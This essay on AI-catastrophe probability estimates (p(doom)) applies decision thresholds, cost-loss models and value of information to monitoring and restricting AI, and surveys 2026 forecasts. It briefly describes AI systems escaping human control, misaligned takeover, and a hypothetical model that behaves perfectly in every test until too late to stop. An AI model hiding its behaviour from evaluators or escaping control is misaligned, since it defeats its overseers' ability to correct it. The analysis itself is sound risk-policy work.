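# Decision thresholds and probability estimates for unlikely AI catastrophes

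## What is being estimated, and what the estimates are for

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, which people in the industry call p(doom), became widely debated in public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than the smartest humans,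 arising from systems that improve themselves. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, cautioned readers against treating his number as an official Anthropic estimate.

Commentators then questioned the 10% estimate itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody had measured or calculated anything. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage implies expertise, and that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The Spanish technology site Xataka went furthest, arguing in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* that the 10% could as well be 90% or 0%. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, so his readers had no idea what to do.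 We can make progress on Forlini's question of what the estimate is for without first resolving the others' objections about where it comes from.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Many probabilities come from counting past cases. An insurer that gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year has looked at what happened to similar drivers. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects something to happen. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

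A probability based on a gut feeling still expresses a belief that should affect a person's choices. Someone who puts 10% on an event should think that a ticket paying $100 if it happens is worth about $10. A ticket on extinction would be worthless to its holder, so that belief has to show in other choices. Xataka's claim therefore goes too far, because a researcher who really believed 0% would have nothing to warn about. Without data, though, other people have much less reason to adopt the researcher's number.

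Specialists and the public can easily interpret the same probability differently. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) says that in the AI safety community, a 20% chance of doom means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Listeners who know probabilities from rain forecasts and surgery odds assume that the expert followed some well-understood procedure. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

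A point estimate gives the probability of an event as a single number, without a range. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is less precise. It is a lower bound that both 11% and 60% would satisfy, though a lower bound is enough for some decisions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, so it can't be done for a single forecast such as a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036. Survival would be consistent with that forecast, which gave it a 90% chance, and after extinction nobody would be left to check.

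Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate an event's frequency. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give the example of car insurance. An insurer might begin with the drivers in one city and then narrow the set by age and type of car. The choice of data might change the estimate by, say, 20%, which insurers can accept. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable set. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

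Expected loss, the probability of an event times the loss if it happens, connects probability estimates with decisions. Suppose that a fire would do $200,000 of damage to a house, and that the owner puts the chance of one in any year somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is then between $200 and $2,000 a year. A smoke alarm that costs $10 a year and prevents a fifth of the damage on average saves between $40 and $400 a year, so the owner can decide to buy it without a more precise estimate. Rewiring the house might prevent nearly all the damage, but it costs $1,000 a year. That is worth the money if the chance of fire is 1% but not if it is 0.1%, so an owner who is considering it has good reason to find out more first.

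The same multiplication gives startling results when the loss is everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the people now alive. The result depends only on the size of the change, so it is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But someone has to estimate how much the work would reduce the risk, and that estimate is at least as hard to check as p(doom) itself.

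### Four different catastrophes

People in the September dispute were as vague about the loss as about its probability. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

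The smallest of these catastrophes is an accident or attack in which an AI system kills fifty people. Courts, insurers and safety regulators already deal with events of that size. If a tenth of humanity died, the death toll would be more than 800 million, far higher than in any war in history, but over seven billion people would be left to rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no one. Permanent loss of human control is a different kind of event, in which people can no longer correct or switch off the AI systems that run things and may or may not die as a result.

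Deaths can at least be put in order. Every extinction is also the death of a tenth of humanity, and every death of a tenth of humanity is also an event that kills fifty. For the same cause and the same deadline, then,

P(extinction) ≤ P(a tenth of humanity dies) ≤ P(at least fifty people die).

The chance of extinction can therefore be no higher than the chance of an event that kills at least fifty people, but it could be much lower. If the chance of such an event is 50%, the chance of extinction could be 10% or one in a million. Smaller harms may still help forecasters estimate the chance of larger ones, as Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)*, but a forecaster who uses them this way has to argue for the link.

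Loss of control does not fit into this order. Humanity could lose control of AI and survive, and terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity while people keep control of every AI system. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes a statement that separates the steps, by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die". Each step has its own probability. With made-up numbers, if there is a 50% chance of building such a system, a 40% chance of then losing control and a 25% chance that everyone then dies, the probability of loss of control is 20% and the probability of extinction is 5%. Chivers (2026) reported Christiano's warning in *Top AI pioneers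 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but the article quotes him on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" rather than extinction.

Such mix-ups were common that month. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, but Amodei had told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart in which experts put the most likely kinds of "catastrophic harm" above 20% by 2030. The chart comes from an MIT study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose criteria for catastrophe include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A survey of AI researchers that Hanania presents in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*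 has a median of 10%, the same as Hubinger's floor, but for "extinction or extreme disempowerment", and extreme disempowerment includes futures in which everyone is alive.

Deadlines change in the same way. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is 2030, and Hubinger about the next decade, which runs to 2036. Shendruk restates Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", and the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say how the risk was spread over the decade, so nobody can convert his figure into one for 2030.

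Much of an apparent disagreement about AI risk can disappear when the question's outcome and time horizon change. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the same 22 forecasters and specialists several questions. The sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave 20%. When the question was whether AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, counting major population decline or very low well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% and 40%.

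A usable forecast states the outcome, the deadline and the cause. For example, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answers separate questions about a smaller harm event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity from any source, and a catastrophe of that size caused directly by AI. Conditions can matter too. MIT's experts assumed that organizations would add no new safeguards, so a reader who expects new safeguards would need to adjust the experts' figures.

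### Three responses and the probability each one needs

Harford asks what forecasts of doom are meant to achieve. He suggests that people sometimes make them as small talk, to win a reputation, or to grab attention, which he thinks draws attention away from other dangers. Forecasts can also help with decisions, but accuracy alone does not guarantee that they will. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have left them making the wrong machines. With AI, it likewise helps to start with the available actions and ask what someone would need to believe to take each one.

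Monitoring is the least demanding of these actions. It means collecting evidence about whether a scenario is becoming more likely, so that people can decide later whether to do something more demanding. The UK's AI Security Institute does this when it tests models before release. It had just done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when CBS News asked the British government about Coxon's claims. The Los Angeles Times describes a California law that supports the same kind of work by setting up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

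Preparation is a more demanding step that puts in place the means to act fast without yet using them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would give Congress the authority to switch off models that threaten the public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Having those tools would not commit anyone to slowing down, but building them takes money and diplomacy, and a power to switch systems off could be misused.

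Restriction targets the scenario itself, for example by halting a training run or limiting a release. OpenAI temporarily paused its own training of a powerful model. Coxon spoke of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The losses from restriction include whatever good the forgone systems would have done, and they fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limiting openly released models, which would require sacrifices from the people and companies that benefit from them.

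The case for thresholds rests mainly on the claim that each of these responses requires a different level of probability. Cheap monitoring can be worthwhile at a probability far too low to justify a ban, so the same estimate can support testing new models but not halting their training. Two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% may then agree on the testing and disagree only about the halt. A large gap between estimates also need not lead to any disagreement about policy. A comment that appears with Hanania's essay says that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies.

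The claim gives an order but no figures. The probability needed to justify restriction depends on its downsides, how much of the risk it would remove and how bad the outcome would be. With eight billion lives at stake, that probability may be very low. However, IDM reports in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and that such a level would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. Monitoring is useful only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no time to wait for more signs of growing capabilities and that AI has to stop now. Someone who agrees with him about the timing will see little use in monitoring, however high or low the probability.

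The literature contains four positions on such estimates. Defenders of thresholds hold that a rough probability is good enough if it shows which side of the threshold a risk is on. Advocates of calibrated forecasting want explicit numbers for well-defined outcomes, so that people can compare, score and improve them. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep probabilities of extinction by AI out of public policy, because no validated method produces them. A fourth approach, from evidence theory, measures plausibility separately from probability, by the strength of the evidence against a scenario. A scenario with little evidence against it counts as plausible even if its probability is low.

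## Why a rough probability can be enough to justify monitoring

In the house-fire example, the smoke alarm pays for itself if the yearly chance of a fire is above 0.025%, and the rewiring does if the chance is above about 0.5%. The owner's estimate of 0.1% to 1% is therefore precise enough to justify the alarm, but not to decide whether to rewire.

The same reasoning works for any protective action. Let p be the probability of the bad event and L the loss it would cause. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. An action that costs C and removes a share r of the expected loss leaves them with an expected bill of C + (1 − r)pL. The action is worth taking when it saves more than it costs, which means that prL > C, or

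p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which an action's expected benefit exceeds its cost. It doesn't contain p, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the threshold and then check whether their estimates fall on different sides of it.

The share r matters as much as p, though the September dispute was almost entirely about p. If an action removes only half as much of the loss as people had assumed, its threshold doubles. If rL is smaller than C, the threshold is above 100%, and the action isn't worth taking even if the catastrophe is certain.

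### Thresholds in weather forecasting, medicine and business

Meteorologists have used this rule since the 1950s and call it the cost-loss model. Someone can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and risk losing L. If the protection works completely, r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Roulston and Smith apply the model to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. When the boy shouts, six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost is $60 and the loss is $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Even if nine in ten of his warnings were false, the villagers would be no worse off answering every one than ignoring them all.

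The model uses averages, which can hide how bad the rare outcomes are. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) therefore considers both the cost-loss ratio and value-at-risk, the loss that only a small, chosen share of outcomes exceeds.

Doctors can also run a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and otherwise test and let the result settle the treatment. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

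Both thresholds rest on the idea that a test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. Suppose a doctor would treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 50%, and one patient's chance is 90%. A test that could move it to 97% or 75% would give the doctor new information, but the patient would be treated either way.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out how to put a price on such information in a 1966 article, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). In his example, a company bidding for a contract doesn't know what the work will cost it or what its cheapest rival will bid. Howard calculates what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either number. Knowing its own cost would raise its expected profit by less than 4%, whereas knowing the rival's bid would double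 it. The bid is worth 27 times as much to know, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. It is worth more because the company can use it to work out exactly how to win the contract.

Howard's measure, the value of information, is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision. No real inquiry can be worth more than perfect information would be.

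### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, a disaster far short of extinction. A restriction, such as halting a class of training runs, would cost $0.5 trillion and halve the probability of the catastrophe. The threshold for justifying the restriction is then a probability of 0.5/(0.5 × 10), or 10%. At a probability of 1%, the restriction would save $50 billion in expectation and cost $500 billion, so someone who puts the probability at 1% should oppose it for now.

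Now suppose there is a monitor, such as a programme of tests on new models. It raises an alarm 80% of the time if the catastrophe is developing, and a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of catastrophe after an alarm. If 1% of 100,000 worlds in the same position are heading for the catastrophe, 1,000 are in danger and 99,000 are safe. The monitor raises an alarm in 800 of the dangerous worlds and 4,950 of the safe ones. Of the 5,750 worlds with an alarm, 800 are in danger, which is about 14%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the alarm justifies the restriction. The monitor is wrong about only 5% of the safe worlds, but 86% of its alarms are false because there are far more safe worlds than dangerous ones.

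If the starting probability is 0.1%, only 100 of the 100,000 worlds are in danger. The monitor catches 80 of them and gives 4,995 false alarms. An alarm raises the probability to only about 1.6%, which is far too low to justify the restriction. Nobody would act on the alarm, so the monitor has no value in this case.

With a starting probability of 1%, the monitor is worth about $11 billion before its running costs. It leads to a timely restriction in 0.8% of worlds, and each of those restrictions saves $5 trillion in expectation, for an average gain of $40 billion. Restrictions happen in 5.75% of all worlds and cost $0.5 trillion each, for an average cost of about $29 billion. The following table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

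| Starting probability | After an alarm | After no alarm | Best course without the monitor | Best course with the monitor | Value of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | No restriction | No restriction | $0 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | No restriction | Restrict after an alarm | $11 billion |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% | No restriction | Restrict after an alarm | $156 billion |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | Restrict now | Restrict after an alarm | $200 billion |
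| 40% | 91% | 12% | Restrict now | Restrict now | $0 |

The monitor has value only if the starting probability is between about 0.7% and 35%. An alarm is 16 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one (80% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 16. The restriction's threshold of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, so an alarm can raise the probability to the threshold only if the odds were already at least 1 to 144, or about 0.7%. If the probability starts above 35%, it stays above 10% even without an alarm, so waiting for one would be a mistake. These limits correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for testing a patient.

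Running costs narrow the range slightly. If the monitor costs $1 billion, the lower limit hardly moves, and if it costs $10 billion, the limit rises to nearly 1%. The most it would make sense to spend on monitoring for this scenario is the value of a perfect monitor, the equivalent of Howard's clairvoyant. A perfect monitor would trigger the restriction in every dangerous world and in no others, which would be worth $45 billion at a starting probability of 1%.

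In the row for 20%, the monitor is worth $200 billion because in most of the safe worlds it avoids an unnecessary restriction. It prevents no catastrophes that an immediate restriction would have missed. Monitoring therefore saves money here even for people who think the risk is large, although it is often presented as the mild option for people who think the risk is small.

### When a better estimate is worth paying for

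In the example, someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 5% should both run the monitor and restrict only after an alarm. A study that settled which of them was right wouldn't change that decision, so they should pay very little for it. The study could still affect how much they should spend on monitoring, because a monitor that cost $50 billion to run would be worth running at 5% but not at 1%.

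Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but they lead to different decisions. This monitor is worth nothing at 0.1% and $11 billion at 1%. Suppose a government gives the two estimates equal weight. Its probability is then 0.55%, which is too low to justify the monitor. A study that could show which estimate was right would have a 50% chance of supporting 1%, in which case the government would gain $11 billion by monitoring. The study is therefore worth about $5.6 billion. A government that believed 1% when the evidence supported 0.1% would lose about $21 billion in expectation, because it would impose restrictions after false alarms.

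Without a monitor, estimates of 5% and 20% lead to opposite decisions about the restriction because they fall on different sides of the 10% threshold. If a government gave the two estimates equal weight, a study that determined which was right would be worth $125 billion. But a good monitor removes most of the conflict, because waiting for an alarm is best at both 5% and 20%, as the table shows. Estimates such as 20% and 40% would still lead to different decisions.

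A small gap between estimates can therefore matter more than a large one. Someone who says p(doom) needs no refining because "even 1% is enough" has to say what it is enough for. In this example, 1% is enough to justify the monitor but is only a tenth of the probability required to justify the restriction.

### Warnings that people can't use

The results depend heavily on how good the monitor is. If its false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, an alarm would multiply the odds by 160, and monitoring would be worthwhile from a starting probability of about 0.07%. At a starting probability of 0.1%, the monitor would be worth about $1 billion. For very unlikely scenarios, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the fifth of real cases the monitor misses. Catching every real case with the original 5% false-alarm rate would lower the minimum starting probability only from about 0.7%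 to 0.55%.

Late warnings have the opposite effect. Suppose that half the true warnings arrive too late for the restriction to work, and that people recognize this and don't impose it. The lower limit then rises to about 1.4%, or about 1.5% if they impose the useless restrictions anyway, so the monitor is worthless at a risk of 1%. The upper limit falls from 35% to about 15%, so someone who puts the risk at 20% should restrict now rather than wait.

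David Krueger objects that there is no time to wait for more signs of growing capabilities. On the strongest reading of his objection, he rejects monitoring because he believes that the risk is above the threshold for restriction and that many of the warnings would come too late. He can believe both without thinking that catastrophe is very likely. Evidence about how long a dangerous capability takes to develop, and how long governments take to respond, would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than another survey of p(doom).

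A timely warning is also useless if people ignore it. Roulston and Smith adapt the cost-loss model to people who lose patience with false alarms. In the simplest version, the share of people who respond to warnings equals the probability at which forecasters issue them, so a service that warns at 30% gets a response from 30% of people. The model also assumes that every forecast probability is equally common. Under these assumptions, when protection costs little compared with the loss, forecasters should wait until they are about 58% sure, even if the standard rule would have them warn at 1%. The British severe-weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which Roulston and Smith suggest this kind of impatience might justify.

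Raising the threshold doesn't help much when the event is very rare, because forecasts as high as 60% hardly ever occur and a service that waits for one will issue almost no warnings. Roulston and Smith find that, for rare events and impatient users, choosing the best threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5% compared with the standard rule, and warnings lose much of the value the standard model would give them.

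False alarms are a serious problem for monitoring unlikely catastrophes. In the worked example, if the initial probability of catastrophe is 1%, the monitor would raise about six false alarms for every true one, and each would lead to a restriction costing $0.5 trillion. After two or three false alarms, a government might well ignore the next alarm. Successful restrictions would make this worse, because people couldn't tell whether a restriction had prevented a catastrophe or none had been coming. If governments acted on only a random half of the alarms, the monitor's value at 1% would fall from $11 billion to under $6 billion.

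People who cite a scenario as a reason for monitoring should therefore be able to name something observable that would show up early if the scenario were developing and would rarely show up otherwise, and to say what they would do on seeing it. Many frightening scenarios don't meet this standard, at least as people usually describe them. For example, a system that behaved perfectly in every test until it was too late to stop would give no warning, so that scenario could not justify testing, however plausible it was.

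A scenario that fails may only need a cheaper response. Take the starting probability of 0.1%, at which an alarm raised the risk to 1.6% and nobody acted. Suppose that governments could also prepare for the catastrophe, for example by building the means to shut systems down quickly, at a cost of $20 billion. If that removed a fifth of the expected loss, its threshold would be 1%. The alarm would now justify preparation, and the monitor would be worth about $0.6 billion. Another possibility is to follow the alarm with a second test of the same quality. If both gave alarms, the probability would rise from 0.1% to about 20%, which is enough for the restriction. That works only if the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first, and two tests that rely on the same method of questioning a model may well be wrong together. (Running monitors for many different scenarios at once multiplies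 the false alarms instead.)

### What economists would pay to reduce the risk

Deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction requires putting a monetary value on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value an existing life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. For a 0.1% risk, the same calculation gives $10,000 per person, or 0.5% of GDP a year for twenty years.

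Jones also builds a formal model. In most of the cases he considers, it supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future, have often made the case for prevention, but Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

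The best level of spending in Jones's model varies a great deal with its assumptions. According to the investment newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario*, it is 8.3% of GDP a year if the chance of extinction over ten years is half the value in the main case, 5.9% if the spending removes 20% of the risk rather than half, and 29.5% if the lives of children and grandchildren count too. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

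Valuing each life at $10 million makes the threshold in the worked example very low. Eight billion lives would be worth $80,000 trillion, so a restriction that cost $0.5 trillion and halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 80,000. P(doom) estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are all far above that, so the disagreement among them would seem not to affect the decision.

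But the result relies on two numbers that are just as hard to estimate. One is the share of the risk that the restriction removes. If it removed a ten-thousandth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would be about 6%, and it would matter again whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. The other is the cost of the restriction, which has to include the lost benefits of the AI it prevents. If advanced AI would make everyone much richer, $0.5 trillion is far too low.

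Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put that benefit into the calculation. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and has to choose between two futures. In one, AI never takes over the world's main decisions, and consumption grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI does take over, and growth may rise to 30% a year, but there is some probability that the AI is misaligned and that everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be total welfare without the takeover and W₁ total welfare with a takeover that goes well, both with future years discounted. The planner should accept the gamble only if (1 − p)W₁ > W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

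p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, the level Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept is 0.28%. Small changes in risk aversion change this figure greatly. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1.5, there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can be. At 2, the tolerable risk falls to about one in 87,000. At 1, the ceiling disappears, and the planner would accept a risk of 45%. At 0.7, the planner would go ahead at any risk short of certain extinction.

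The ceiling on welfare explains why the figure is so low when risk aversion is 1.5. The published results imply that people at today's level of consumption already have more than 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them. Even 30% growth for ever could add less than 1%, which doesn't justify more than a small fraction of a 1% risk of losing everything. It is doubtful that people are so close to the ceiling, and this assumption affects the answer more than any forecast about AI. Two planners who put the risk after a takeover at 1% and 40% would both refuse the gamble if their risk aversion were 1.5, and both accept it if it were 1. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion and advise caution, because people's attitudes to ordinary risks may not carry over to the survival of humanity.

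The gains from AI also depend on what would happen without it. A forum post extends Jones's earlier work, *The AI Dilemma*, by adding the possibilities of pausing deployment to work on safety and of growth from other sources. The post finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risk, since people then give up less by declining that risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk completely. For this they set risk aversion at 1, which gives lower amounts than their preferred value does. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year forever. Applying the same formula to lower probabilities gives about 19% for a 1% risk, about 2% for a 0.1% risk, and about 0.2% for a 0.01% risk.

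Someone who shares the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of p(doom), which is below 0.01%, would be willing to pay far less today than Growiec and Prettner claim. They write that even on his estimate the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year, but their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over. It then includes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, because the AI's goals can't be corrected, for a total risk of nearly 2%. To get down to LeCun's 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner have to assume that such powerful AI has only a 50% chance of arriving and then only a 1% chance of taking over.

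Even 0.2% of world consumption is more than $100 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but the gap is so large that the case for spending more doesn't depend on whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, provided that the money would reduce it. Willingness to pay is calculated for eliminating the risk completely, so like the clairvoyant's price it is an upper limit. When the risk is small, a research programme or a monitor that removes a hundredth of it is worth roughly a hundredth as much.

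## The case for calibrated forecasts of catastrophe

A decision threshold is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it. Forecasters argue that everyone who makes a decision about AI relies on such a probability, even if they never write it down. In the worked example, halting a class of training runs was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. A government that accepted those costs and benefits but let the training go ahead would be acting as if the chance were lower. Critics who call the risk negligible also rely on an estimate, as do people who recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, since someone has to decide how wide the range is.

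The government's choice shows only that it puts the risk below 10%. It would make the same choice at 5% or at one in a million, so forecasters need other reasons for writing down a particular number.

Numbers are easier to compare than words. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers differed widely. If two officials agree that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely", one may mean 5% and the other 0.01%. In the worked example, only the 5% estimate would justify a monitor.

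A series of forecasts can also show that opinion is changing. In December 2021 the forecasting platform Metaculus published a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December. It was 45% on 28 January, when President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility", and it rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't show that a platform is calibrated, but a government that had planned to evacuate its embassy when the forecast reached 40% would have had reason to do so by 28 January, almost four weeks before the invasion.

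Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, puts most weight on accountability. He noticed early on that many experts made very vague predictions and rarely had to answer for them. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. People can't settle a forecast of extinction by waiting, but they can check the same forecasters' predictions about earlier developments, and they have less reason to trust someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress.

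Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run most of the studies in this field. He discusses its first tournament on catastrophic risks in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says the experts and the accurate forecasters may both be wrong, but once their beliefs are recorded, a reader who is much more or much less worried can ask why.

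### The main surveys

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part: 80 superforecasters, who were generalists with accurate records on questions whose answers are now known, and 89 experts. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes roughly 3% as the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, but the experts and the superforecasters disagreed widely.

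The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Arvind Narayanan advises it and thinks it is extremely valuable, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. He and Kapoor object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Forecasters considered one scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and one of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. The middle column, which assumes neither scenario, comes from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*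 (2026).

| Deadline | If progress is slow | No condition | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

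A world of slow AI progress might also have more cautious companies or calmer relations between governments, which would lower the risk by themselves. The difference between the slow and rapid columns therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of slowing AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a policy is in place, but policymakers want to know what the policy would cause.

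The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. The experts' answers therefore imply a probability of roughly 15% by then.

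Saeri and colleagues conducted the MIT study behind the chart in Scribner's article. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global loss of privacy.

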